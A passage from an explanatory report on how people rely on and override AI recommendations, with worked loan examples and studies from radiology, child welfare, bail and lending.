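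When AI advice is usually right, following it more often will raise a score for appropriate reliance, even if people get no better at telling right advice from wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which adding explanations to AI advice raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But there was no evidence that explanations helped participants tell right advice from wrong. They correctly overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

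Trust ratings are a less direct measure of decision quality. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who gave higher ratings on a scale of trust and reliance agreed with the AI's advice more often, but agreement doesn't show that their decisions were correct. The correlation was moderate (*r* = 0.425), so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement. Participants with higher ratings also used the underlying evidence less, which is worrying if their job is to catch errors.

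Raees and Papangelis selected 22 experiments because each measured appropriate reliance objectively. Twenty of them also collected subjective ratings, such as confidence or trust. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people switched to its answer. Raees and Papangelis argue that none of these additional measures shows whether people relied on the AI appropriately, though ratings can help explain how people experienced the system.

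### Measures of appropriate reliance

Better measures compare a person's first answer, the AI's advice and the final answer with the truth. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) describes the two most common, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR), which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses both and several simpler fractions. Researchers can use a measure called weight of advice when the decision is about an amount.

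| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| RAIR | Wrong first answers that people changed to match right advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice |
| RSR | Right first answers that people kept despite wrong advice ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice |
| Accuracy with initial disagreement | Right final answers after an initial disagreement ÷ all initial disagreements |
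| Switch fraction | Switches to the AI's answer ÷ all initial disagreements |
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the AI's ÷ all answers |
| Weight of advice | (Final figure − first figure) ÷ (advised figure − first figure) |

If the joinery's loan officer had first thought of $65,000, then seen the model's $45,000 and settled on $55,000, the weight of advice would be 0.5. This measures how far the officer moved toward the model's figure, but not whether moving was wise.

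*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides figures for several of these measures. It pools ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos but not lending. When people's first answers differed from the AI's, they adopted right advice 34% of the time (RAIR) and kept their own right answer against wrong advice 80% of the time (RSR). The 80% is less impressive than it looks because people mostly kept their first answers whether or not they were right. The AI was right in about 62% of these disagreements, so people would have done better by always deferring to it. The rates above imply that their final answers were right in only about 52%.

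Reporting only RAIR or only RSR can hide a change in how readily people follow the AI. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with explanations based only on features of the case, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation. People who saw examples seem to have followed the AI more readily whether it was right or wrong, which would have looked like an improvement if only RAIR had been reported.

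RAIR and RSR both leave out cases where the person's first answer already matched the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that we can't infer reliance from those cases, because the person may have reached the same conclusion independently. Excluding them makes sense for studying the influence of advice, but it can make an overseer seem better at catching errors than they are. Suppose a model makes 100 errors and the officer's first answer matches the model's in 80 of those cases. If the officer keeps the right answer in the other 20, RSR is 100%, but the correction rate is only 20%.

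Researchers also calculate overreliance in different ways. Raees and Papangelis list one formula that divides the number of right answers people abandoned by the number of times they initially disagreed with the AI. Another formula, 100% minus RSR, divides the same number by only the disagreements in which the person was initially right. On the pooled figures from Berger and colleagues, overreliance is about 8% by the first formula and 20% by the second.

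The Chinese small-business lender can't calculate RAIR or RSR because its officers never give an answer before seeing the AI's recommendation. It could still calculate the correction rate and the false override rate if it knew which recommendations were right.

### When nobody observes the outcome

A lender usually doesn't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, which is known as the selective labels problem. It can therefore check its officers' overrides only when they approve applicants whom the model would have refused.

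Random assignment solves part of the problem. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, propose giving the AI's recommendation to the human decision-maker in a random selection of cases and withholding it in the rest. Suppose a lender does this with two groups of 1,000 applicants:

| | Without recommendations | With recommendations |
|---|---|---|
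| Approved and repaid | 540 | 570 |
| Approved and defaulted | 60 | 50 |
| Refused | 400 | 380 |

Let *S* be the number of applicants in each group who would repay if they got a loan. Nobody knows *S*, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups. Officers without recommendations wrongly refused *S* − 540 applicants and wrongly approved 60, for a total of *S* − 480 errors. Officers with recommendations wrongly refused *S* − 570 and wrongly approved 50, for a total of *S* − 520. Subtracting one total from the other cancels *S* and shows that the recommendations prevented 40 errors, even though the lender doesn't know either total.

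The method assumes that applicants behave the same whether or not the officer saw a recommendation, so officers shouldn't tell applicants about it. Sharing one loan budget between both groups can also distort the comparison, because an extra approval in one group can force a refusal in the other.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether to release someone on a signed promise or require cash bail. In randomly selected hearings, the judge received a recommendation based on a formula that scores age and criminal history. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9% of hearings where the judge did not see it and 75.5% of hearings where the judge did. The judge's error rate did not change, which an evaluation that measured only agreement would not have shown.

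That comparison shows whether the advice helped the judge, but the case for oversight also depends on whether the judge improved on the formula. The formula decided no cases alone in the trial, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how it would have performed. In 89 of the 943 hearings without recommendations, the judge required cash bail where the formula favored release without it, so nobody knows how those people would have behaved if the formula had been followed. D'Amour explains that one end of the range comes from assuming all such people would have caused trouble, and the other from assuming none would. The judge also released 195 people for whom the formula favored cash bail, and their behavior is on record. Despite the unknown cases, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the formula alone would have made significantly more errors than the judge about missed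 court dates and new violent crime, largely by requiring cash bail from people who did not need it.

Some researchers use assignment that is only roughly random. If loan files go to officers in rotation, strict and lenient officers see similar applicants, so the repayment record on the lenient officers' extra loans gives some idea of how applicants refused by strict officers would have performed. This works best if lenient officers approve everyone a strict officer would, plus some others, and less well if the officers prefer different kinds of applicants.

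Others estimate the profit a refused loan would have made from the repayment records of similar borrowers. Suppose a loan earns $6,000 if the borrower repays and loses $30,000 if the borrower defaults. If 6% of similar borrowers defaulted, the expected profit is $3,840, and refusing the loan looks like a mistake. But D'Amour points out that people may use facts that nobody recorded. If the officer refused because the owner couldn't produce any invoices, the true risk of default might be 20%, and the expected loss would be $1,200. The estimate is least reliable when officers override recommendations for good reasons that are not in the data.

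Researchers can avoid the problem of missing outcomes by giving participants old cases whose outcomes the researchers know, such as loans that a lender made years ago. They can then calculate the correction rate and the false override rate directly. But the sample leaves out everyone the lender refused, and participants can't call applicants for soft information.

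## How do people weigh a recommendation against their own judgement?

When a recommendation contradicts a loan officer's existing view of an applicant, the officer has to decide how far to change that view. The officer can use probability theory to work this out if they know how strong their own view and the recommendation are as evidence, and how much the two overlap.

### The Bayesian benchmark

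Suppose one in ten firms like the joinery defaults, which in odds is 1 to 9. On the video call the owner can't name the firm's main customers, and this is three times as common among firms that default as among firms that repay. The model also gives a warning, which is six times as common among firms that default. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that among firms with the same outcome one tells you nothing about the other, Bayes' rule is to multiply:

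posterior odds = prior odds × strength of own evidence × strength of the model's evidence

That gives 1/9 × 3 × 6 = 2. Odds of 2 to 1 are a 67% chance of default.

Now suppose the officer's evidence is the weak bank balances in March and April. The model has already used those balances, so its factor of six includes them, and multiplying by three as well would count them twice. The right odds are 1/9 × 6, or 2 to 3, which is a 40% chance. An officer who multiplied by both factors would still get 67%.

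### Two errors in reading X-rays

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) compared 227 professional radiologists with this benchmark. The radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. They estimated how likely each possible abnormality was and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The AI was a 2019 image classifier that used only the X-ray. Many of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers treated the average judgment of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer.

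The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions shrank the average gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18%, but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced their average error by 4%.

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues asked some of the radiologists to judge the same patients with and without the AI, and estimated how they combined the two sources:

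log(reported odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

An ideal reviewer has *b* = *d* = 1. The radiologists had a *b* of 0.26 and a *d* of 0.88, so they gave the AI far too little weight. Evidence that should have multiplied the odds by six multiplied them by only about 1.6 (6 to the power of 0.26). The radiologists also appear to have mistakenly treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, even though both came largely from the same image. The equation fit the data best under that assumption.

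The two errors can reinforce or offset each other. The table applies the radiologists' weights to the loan example, purely as an illustration, for an officer whose own evidence has a strength of three and who would therefore put the chance of default at 25% without the model:

| Relation between the two sources | Strength of the model's evidence | Right answer | Answer with the radiologists' weights |
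|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 6 | 67% | 38% |
| The model has already used the officer's evidence | 6 | 40% | 38% |
| The model has already used the officer's evidence | 2 | 18% | 31% |

In the second row the errors nearly cancel, and the officer is about right by luck. In the third row the officer treats the model's mild warning as fresh evidence and raises the estimated risk of default, when it should fall from 25% to 18%. The weak balances alone would triple the odds of default, but everything the model used, including the balances, only doubles them, so the rest of the file must be reassuring.

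This third situation was common in the experiment. In 22.5% of the assessments, the correct adjustment and the adjustment radiologists would make if they ignored the overlap pointed in opposite directions, and there the AI made them less accurate. It also made them slightly less accurate in the 52.4% of assessments where ignoring the overlap could lead them to adjust too far. It helped a lot in the remaining 25.1%, and the gains and losses roughly canceled. By contrast, someone whose only error is to give the AI too little weight adjusts in the right direction but not far enough, so seeing the AI's prediction can't make their decisions worse.

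These are averages, and 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite two later analyses of which radiologists benefit. Experience and unaided skill didn't reliably predict who would benefit, but radiologists with a more realistic idea of their own accuracy gained more.

Agarwal and colleagues also worked out who should decide which cases, given how the radiologists behaved. For one common finding, if missing the condition was serious enough, the best policy would involve a radiologist in 51% of cases and leave the rest to the AI. In most of that 51%, the radiologist would work without seeing the AI's prediction. If the radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, the best policy would have assigned far more cases to a radiologist working with the AI. The researchers leave open whether training could teach radiologists to do this, and whether these results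 apply to generative AI.

Applying the result to finance is extrapolation, but the overlap problem is easy to see there. If a clearing house's risk committee adds margin because markets have been turbulent, it may be counting the turbulence twice, since the model has already rescaled past price moves to account for it.

### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and anchoring

The benchmark assumes that people have examined the evidence, and often they haven't. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a recommendation even when available information shows it is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two forms. People make errors of commission when they act on a wrong recommendation, as the officer would by refusing the joinery without asking about the spring dip. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the system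 didn't flag it, as the officer would by not checking forged invoices because the score looked normal.

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experimental studies published since 2015. Drawing also on earlier reviews, Romeo and Conti report that people are more likely to follow automation uncritically when its output is hard to verify, when they are mentally overloaded, and when it has been reliable so far. They included only studies that focused on automation bias or overreliance, so the review is a better guide to when people rely too much on automation than to how often they do.

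Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people stop using a model after seeing it make mistakes, sometimes even when they have clear evidence that it is still more accurate than they are. In lending, the selective labels problem could make this aversion one-sided. Officers see when an approved borrower defaults but not when a refused applicant would have repaid, so they may come to distrust only the model's approvals.

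De-Arteaga and colleagues observed that research on automation bias had mostly studied diagnosis, where somebody could know the truth, while research on algorithm aversion had mostly studied predictions about the future. Lending depends on such predictions, so this would suggest that loan officers are prone to aversion. But the radiologists in the later experiment were making diagnoses and still gave the AI too little weight, so the type of task can't be the whole explanation. It may matter more whether people have formed a view of their own. The radiologists had studied the image and had their own judgement to compare with the AI's prediction, which a loan officer with two minutes per file would not have.

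Anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever comes first, can produce either pattern. The joinery's officer started from the model's $45,000 and went up to $65,000, but might have settled on a higher figure after starting from the $80,000 the firm requested. In most experiments, the anchor is people's own first answer, which could be one reason why participants in the data pooled by Berger and colleagues mostly kept that answer even when the advice was right. For officers at the Chinese small-business lender, the anchor is the model's report. Most experiments may therefore underestimate how strongly a recommendation influences people who see it before anything else.

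### Less effort with a better model

Checking a recommendation takes effort, and the better the AI, the less often that effort catches an error. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a working paper by Dell'Acqua from the early 2020s, presents a simple model of this. Suppose that checking a job application always reveals the right answer, but takes effort equal to a tenth of the value of a right decision. If the AI's recommendation has a 25% chance of being wrong, the recruiter checks, and the decision is right. If the chance is 5%, checking isn't worth the effort, and one decision in 20 is wrong. The firm gets worse decisions with the better AI, even though the recruiter behaves sensibly in both cases.

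Dell’Acqua then hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each for a software job and judge the candidates on mathematical ability alone. The résumés described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so their test scores supplied the right answers. One group had no AI. The others got recommendations that were right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time, and knew which. The first 12 résumés were practice, with feedback, and the remaining 32 counted. The figures below add the estimated effect of each AI to the average for the group without one:

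| Accuracy of the AI | Recommendations followed | Time per résumé | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20 seconds | 72% |
| About 75% | 53% | 30 seconds | 75% |
| About 85% | 74% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| More than 99% | 85% | 19 seconds | 85% |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 50% longer on each résumé than anyone else. Those with the 85% AI spent about as long as recruiters with no AI. The experiment therefore shows that the weaker AI made people work harder, but not that the stronger one made them work less than they would have alone. The groups opened about the same number of résumé sections.

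The evidence on accuracy is thinner. The one-point difference between the 75% and 85% groups could easily be chance (*p* ≈ 0.5). The group with the weaker AI did better on a ten-point scale that also accounted for recruiters' confidence, but the difference was only borderline significant. The paper's best-known claim, that a better AI can lead to worse decisions, rests mostly on that second measure.

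Inattention can't explain everything in the table either. Recruiters with the 85% AI overrode about 26% of its recommendations, although only about 15% were wrong, so many of their overrides must have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. A recruiter who accepted every recommendation would have scored about ten points higher than these recruiters did. The experiment also doesn't give a firm reason to choose a less accurate AI, because recruiters with the 75% AI did only about as well as that AI would have done alone, and clearly worse than the 85% AI would have.

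Recruiters with a lot of hiring experience gained about three points from the 75% accurate AI, while less experienced recruiters gained almost nothing. With the near-perfect AI, the experienced recruiters gained 11 points and the others gained 17. Dell'Acqua interprets this to mean that experienced recruiters think for themselves more, which helps when the AI is often wrong and hurts when it is almost always right.

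### Do higher stakes make people more careful?

If people skip checks because checking takes effort, then more serious consequences for mistakes should lead them to check more. The evidence for this is weak and mixed.

Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, asked 52 online participants to diagnose an invented bone disease in computer-generated creatures. They judged 40 images alone, then again with advice from an AI, which was right for 28 of them. One group could earn a £1.50 bonus and was told that the disease was mild. The other could earn £4.50, had to be more accurate to keep it, and was told that the disease was life-threatening.

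With the AI's advice, the high-stakes group spent longer on each diagnosis but was no more accurate, and it accepted wrong advice significantly more often. When participants had been right at first and the AI was wrong, the typical person in the high-stakes group kept the right answer 33% of the time, compared with 42% in the low-stakes group. That difference was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.054).

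Extra time seems to have helped people keep a right answer against wrong advice only when stakes were low. In the low-stakes group, the odds of doing so tripled with each standard deviation of extra time. Johnson suggests that when stakes were high, pressure may have led people who were unsure of their own reading to defer to the AI, perhaps to share the responsibility.

Haduong and Smith (2024), in an earlier paper also called *Raising the Stakes*, reached a more favorable conclusion. Crowd workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Some got a fixed payment. Others started with a bonus and lost part of it for each mistake, either 80 cents out of $2 or 10 cents out of $1. People who lost 80 cents per mistake adopted correct advice more often than those on fixed pay and were no worse at resisting wrong advice. Those who lost 10 cents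 were worse at resisting wrong advice than those on fixed pay.

These effects were tiny. Accuracy was 48% with fixed pay and 49% with the bonus, no better than guessing. People who can't tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for judging the AI's advice, however much they care. Neither experiment found that higher stakes made final decisions more accurate. However, a bonus of a few dollars is a poor proxy for a loan officer's sales targets, let alone a bank's solvency.

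### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

A fault in a child-welfare screening tool gave researchers a rare chance to see what trained staff do with wrong scores. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced the statistical tool for its child-welfare hotline in August 2016. Call workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. This is an allocation decision because the agency investigates about as many reports as its resources allow. The tool uses government records to give each report a score from 1 to 20. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home is high enough, the tool labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker who wants to close it needs a supervisor's approval.

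For part of the period up to the end of 2017, a fault gave the tool wrong inputs, often zeros for facts that were in the records. Most scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions.

Workers investigated 66% of the cases that the tool labeled mandatory, and 57% of those that got the label by mistake. They therefore overrode 43% of the mistaken labels, even though each override required a supervisor's approval. The 66% includes the mistaken labels, so the investigation rates for correctly and mistakenly labeled cases must have differed by more than nine points.

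Workers did better when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others. The investigations mostly supported these decisions. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range. When the displayed score was too high, workers showed no clear pattern of this kind except in the highest range.

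Before the tool arrived, workers investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified for the mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71%. This change suggests that they weren't protected from the tool's errors simply by ignoring it. They seem to have used the score as one piece of evidence among several.

The conditions were also unusually good for catching errors. The workers heard the call, which the tool did not use, and could look up the same records that the fault had turned into zeros, so they had evidence that the error did not affect. A radiologist and an AI that read the same blurred X-ray, by contrast, may well make the same mistake. The workers had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start after such a tool is in place would do as well, but their data can't answer that. The results also don't show that the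 workers would catch errors in the model itself. The study counted a score as wrong only if it differed from the one the tool should have displayed, so a bad prediction that the model had calculated correctly would have counted as right.

### Risk scores and caution

A recommendation can change how much risk people are willing to accept, as well as their estimate of the risk. In the earlier example, a bad loan costs the lender $20,000 and refusing a sound firm costs $3,000, so the lender should refuse an applicant when the chance of default is above 13% (3,000 ÷ 23,000). An officer who has just looked at a risk score might treat a bad loan as if it cost $30,000, which would lower the cutoff to 9%. The officer would then refuse an applicant with a 10% chance of default, even though their estimate of the risk had not changed.

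Ben Green and Yiling Chen found signs of such a shift in experiments with simulated bail and lending decisions. *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a summary of Chen's 2020 talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, reports that participants who saw risk scores became more risk-averse and showed additional bias. In a later experiment by the pair, scores made participants more cautious about government loans and reduced the aid they granted by 8.3%. In that experiment's bail setting, scores made participants respond more strongly to risk, which widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9%. Government Technology, a trade publication, reports that participants did not seem to notice that their thinking had changed.

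People can also treat the same score differently depending on whom it describes. In the bail experiment in *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019), participants were 36.4% more likely to go above the score when the defendant was Black, and 21.5% less likely to go below it. A perfectly even-handed score could therefore still lead to unequal decisions. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) extended the research to lending and argued that such systems should be judged by the accuracy, reliability and fairness of the decisions people make with them, not by the model alone.

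The participants in these experiments were not judges or loan officers, and evidence from real decisions is mixed. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Kentucky bail decisions in which judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Their own data from the child-welfare hotline show no sign that workers applied the mandatory label more strictly to Black children.

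To find out whether risk scores were making its loan officers more cautious, a lender would have to compare how often officers with and without the scores approve applicants they consider equally risky. Checking the officers' estimates of default risk would not show this, because officers could become more cautious while their estimates stayed just as accurate.

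## What do people know that the model does not, and do their overrides pay?

Loan officers may override a model's recommendation because they have learned something about the applicant. They may also do it because they are behind on a target, come from the same part of the country as the applicant, or are tired after hours of reading files. These overrides can look the same in the records, so researchers have tried to tell them apart by working out which ones made money.

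### Putting a price on an override

The fullest attempt uses 18,490 loans that 24 officers at the Chinese small-business lender approved in 2024. The company assigns applications to officers at random, so on average no officer gets an easier set of borrowers. Chen and colleagues know what these loans earned on the officers' terms, which is the present value of everything the borrower paid minus the sum lent. They have to estimate what the loans would have earned on the AI's terms.

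In Chen and colleagues' worked example, the AI recommended a credit limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, and the officer approved 200,000 yuan at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000 yuan and repaid it within the year, which earned the lender 5,933 yuan. The researchers assume that with half the limit, the borrower would have drawn half as much, repaid on the same schedule and paid the AI's higher rate, earning the lender 3,491 yuan. They measure what the officer added as the difference, 2,442 yuan, divided by the amount drawn, which gives 2.44%. If the AI would have refused the applicant, they assume that the lender would have lent the money to somebody else at the average interest rate on loans approved the month before.

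By this method, the average loan earned 13,153 yuan on the officers' terms and 12,109 yuan on the AI's, a gain of about 9%. But on about 43% of the loans, the officer's terms earned less than the AI's would have. The worst 1% of decisions cost the lender at least 24% of the amount drawn, while the best 1% gained 11% or a little more.

Most of the gain came from lending more. In the example, the AI's terms earned more per yuan lent, 7.0% against the officer's 5.9%. If the lender could have lent the other 50,000 yuan to a similar borrower on the AI's terms, it would have made 6,982 yuan in total, about 1,000 more than it did. The officer's decision therefore paid only if the lender had money to spare and no equally good borrower for it. That may well have been true here, since the lender brought officers back partly because its model was rejecting too many applicants. A lender with a fixed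 budget could make the same overrides and end up worse off.

### What the officers wrote down

Officers at this lender have to record the reasons for each decision. Research assistants sorted 2,000 of these comments by topic, and Chen and colleagues used the results to train a language model that sorted the rest. They looked for four kinds of soft information:

- **Business prospects.** One borrower was training apprentices in order to expand into new markets.
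- **Family support.** Another had two daughters with little debt who were willing to help the business.
- **Reasons for a lawsuit or an odd cash flow.** One borrower's debts had risen because of work on the family home, which was now finished.
- **Referrals.** One officer asked a colleague who had handled a loan application from the borrower's spouse, and heard that the couple were generally credible.

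The explanation for the joinery's weak spring would belong to the third kind.

The table gives the difference in the officer's added profit between loans with each feature and loans without it, in percentage points of the amount drawn. A dagger marks half-year figures that could easily be due to chance.

| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | All of 2024 | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
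| Long comment from the officer | 25% | +0.37 | +0.26† | +0.48 |
| Comment on business prospects | 14% | +0.22 | +0.02† | +0.47 |
| Comment on family support | 13% | +0.46 | +0.20† | +0.79 |
| Lawsuit or odd cash flow explained | 15% | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.48 |
| Referral | 34% | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.15† |
| Officer and borrower from the same province | 5% | −1.00 | −1.57 | −0.31† |
| Application handled by staff in a remote area | 13% | −0.60 | −0.88 | −0.20† |
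| Officer behind on approvals that day | 41% | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | 38% | −1.47 | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had already processed | 18% | −0.48 | −0.35 | −0.74 |
| Approved in the busiest hours | 26% | −0.23 | 0.00† | −0.60 |
| Approved just before or after a holiday | 5% | −0.39 | −0.22† | −0.85 |

A comment about family support is associated with about 460 yuan of extra profit per 100,000 yuan drawn. All twelve features, together with the month, the industry and the officer, explain only about 3% of the variation in profit between overrides.

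These figures are also a flawed measure of the value of the officers' information. Suppose an officer doubles the AI's amount for everyone. One borrower, who has a supportive family, earns the lender 6% on each yuan, and another earns it 2%. By the researchers' measure, the officer has added 3% on the first loan and 1% on the second, despite treating both borrowers identically. A trait that predicts a profitable borrower, such as family support, can therefore appear to predict a good override.

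Chen and colleagues ran another test that is less exposed to this problem because it compares the actual profits of loans that would have earned similar amounts on the AI's terms. Long comments, explained anomalies and referrals were still associated with higher profits, and comments on business prospects were weakly associated with them. The link with family support was no longer distinguishable from zero. The best-supported kind of soft information is therefore probably an explanation of something odd in the file, which makes sense because the model's data can show that an account dipped but not why.

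### Favors, targets and tiredness

The lower rows of the table cover three other influences on officers. One is a conflict between the officer's interests and the lender's, which economists call an agency problem. For example, an officer might go easy on someone from home. Loan officers are also supposed to visit and monitor the front-line staff who help borrowers apply. They probably visit remote provinces less often, which makes it easier for staff there to pass on misleading applications. Officers had targets too, and a large screen in the meeting room showed everyone's progress in real time. Officers who were behind on their targets added less value.

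The evidence for favoritism is weaker than it looks. "Home" here means the same province, and a Chinese province can have tens of millions of people. The link also disappeared in the stricter test, while the links with remote staff and with falling behind on approvals remained.

Another influence is algorithm aversion. One officer told the researchers that with more than ten years of experience, "we have better judgement than the model." Chen and colleagues can't observe this attitude directly, so they look at two situations in which the AI should have the advantage. In the first, the borrower also owes money to other lenders, which complicates the loan. Officers did much worse on these loans, but perhaps because the loans were hard to judge, not because the officers disliked the AI. In the second, the officer asks for documents that the AI has already processed. These requests might reflect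 distrust, or just the checking that an overseer is supposed to do. Officers who made them also recorded less soft information, and once Chen and colleagues accounted for all the features together, the requests were no longer clearly linked to worse performance.

The proxies for tiredness are the busiest hours of the day (10 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 5 p.m.) and working time next to public holidays. Their effects are small and didn't hold up under the stricter test.

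On July 1, 2024, the lender began evaluating its officers equally on the number of loans they approved and the default rate on loans they had approved in the previous 12 months. Before then, it had not explicitly counted loan quality. After the change, comments on business prospects and family support were associated with larger gains, and the losses linked to a shared home province or remote staff shrank by more than three quarters. But falling behind on approvals was linked to larger losses, as were both signs of algorithm aversion and working in the busiest hours. Chen and colleagues suggest that officers who had to answer for defaults relied less on the AI and found the work more tiring.

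The new policy may not have caused all of this. The lender split its loan department from its sales department at about the same time, and no group of officers stayed on the old terms for comparison.

### Only approved loans

Chinese privacy law prevents the lender from keeping records of rejected applicants, so all of these results come from approved loans. The company told the researchers that officers rarely reject an applicant whom the AI has approved. If so, in nearly all the missing cases, both the officer and the AI refused the loan, and leaving those cases out doesn't distort the comparison much. But it also means that the officers' most consequential overrides were approvals of people the AI had turned down, so the study offers little evidence on whether people can catch a model's bad approvals.

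The results also depend on how the lender collects its debts. About 16% of the borrowers were more than ten days late with a payment, but nearly all eventually repaid the principal. China does not allow personal bankruptcy, and the company may contact a late borrower's relatives and business associates to shame the borrower into paying. A loan recovered this way counts as profitable, even if the shaming harmed the borrower. Generous overrides would be riskier for a lender in a country that allows personal bankruptcy.

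### An experiment with a slider

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, used a randomized experiment to estimate what would have happened without the overrides. They studied 428 firms that sold goods on credit and subscribed to a service whose neural network scored each customer from 0 to 100 and recommended a credit limit. On November 30, 2018, the service gave a random half of the firms a slider for raising or lowering that limit, and told them to use it if they had information of their own. The other half continued to see only the model's recommended limit.

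Firms without the slider could still depart from the model within their own rules, so the experiment compares more discretion with less, rather than human decisions with the model's. The service didn't record how firms moved the slider, so Costello and colleagues inferred it from the credit firms gave.

Firms with the slider increased their departures from the model by 18% more than the other firms did. They made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, moving credit toward customers with lower scores without lending more overall. Over the next two months, they had a 13% larger reduction in customers falling behind on payments.

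The improvement came almost entirely from private firms with no public accounts and no social media presence. For public companies, and for private ones with a Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn account, the extra discretion made no detectable difference. Costello and colleagues infer that the model already had access to enough information about those customers from other sources. If they are right, human knowledge will help with fewer customers as models gain access to more data, and there may already be considerably fewer than in 2018.

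Discretion made payment worse among customers who bought from many suppliers. Firms may have been offering these customers generous credit to win their business, since total orders rose by 68% more at firms with the slider. The data don't identify which customers placed those orders. If customers with many suppliers did, overriding a model trained to predict late payment could have been reasonable for a firm that also wants sales, even though payment got worse.

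Two months is a short time to judge credit decisions, and the researchers did not preregister which groups of customers they would compare. Costello also served on the advisory board of the company that ran the service.

### Reviewing the same facts

In both settings, people had information that the model lacked. Can they improve on a model when they can add only their own reading of the file?

One study suggests that human reviewers can recognize risk that an algorithm misses. The online lender LendingClub selected some borrowers at random for verification, which gave a person the chance to review the algorithm's decision. Woo, Kim and Ryu, in *Second Opinions* (2026), compared borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles and found that human review led to significantly higher interest rates. The reviewers' changes also helped predict who would default, even after accounting for the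 AI's own prediction. A higher rate can itself cause a default by making the loan harder to repay, but Woo and colleagues conclude that the reviewers had recognized riskier borrowers.

They attribute the changes to reviewers processing the same information differently, and possibly also to caution. The distinction matters to borrowers because a reviewer who reads the file better will raise rates for risky borrowers, whereas one who is merely cautious will also raise them for sound borrowers.

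*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes a less encouraging experiment at a large German savings bank, in which 27 experienced bankers judged whether customers should invest in certain personal loans. The bankers saw the same seven facts about each loan as the AI, including the borrower's income and the loan's purpose. They gave a first opinion, saw the AI's risk estimate and then made a final recommendation. They earned ten euros if a randomly chosen recommendation proved right.

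The bankers' final recommendations differed from the AI's in 30% of cases. Overall, they were right three percentage points less often than the AI's, a difference that could easily be chance. Each recommendation was either to invest or not, so the bankers were right in about 45% of the cases where they disagreed with the AI. If the AI was right about 73% of the time, as it was in earlier tests, disagreeing with it at random would have been right only about 27% of the time. The bankers had some ability to tell the AI's good judgments from its bad ones, but they needed to be right in more than half of their disagreements to improve on the AI.

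Yang and colleagues also passed the advice on to real customers, who followed it more readily when told that a banker had worked with the AI than when told it came from the AI alone. They followed advice labeled as coming from a human just as readily as advice labeled as joint work. A further online experiment suggested that emotional trust was the main reason, with no sign that people thought the banker had made the advice more accurate. The extra trust left customers better off, but it would have hurt them if the advice had been bad.

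Some of what people add may also be easy for a model to learn. *Managers versus Machines* (2022) studies a commercial bank where managers adjust the credit ratings that a scorecard proposes. An algorithm could predict the managers' final ratings with more than 95% accuracy, partly from recorded assessments of the quality of a borrower's management, so most of the adjustments must have followed regular patterns. But somebody still had to make those assessments, and predicting a manager's rating accurately doesn't mean predicting accurately whether the borrower will repay.

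### When machines beat underwriters

The strongest evidence against human lending decisions comes from car loans. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams) used 140,000 applications randomly divided between human underwriters and an algorithm. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. The published version reports that human performance fell sharply on riskier and more complex loans, while the algorithm's stayed fairly stable.

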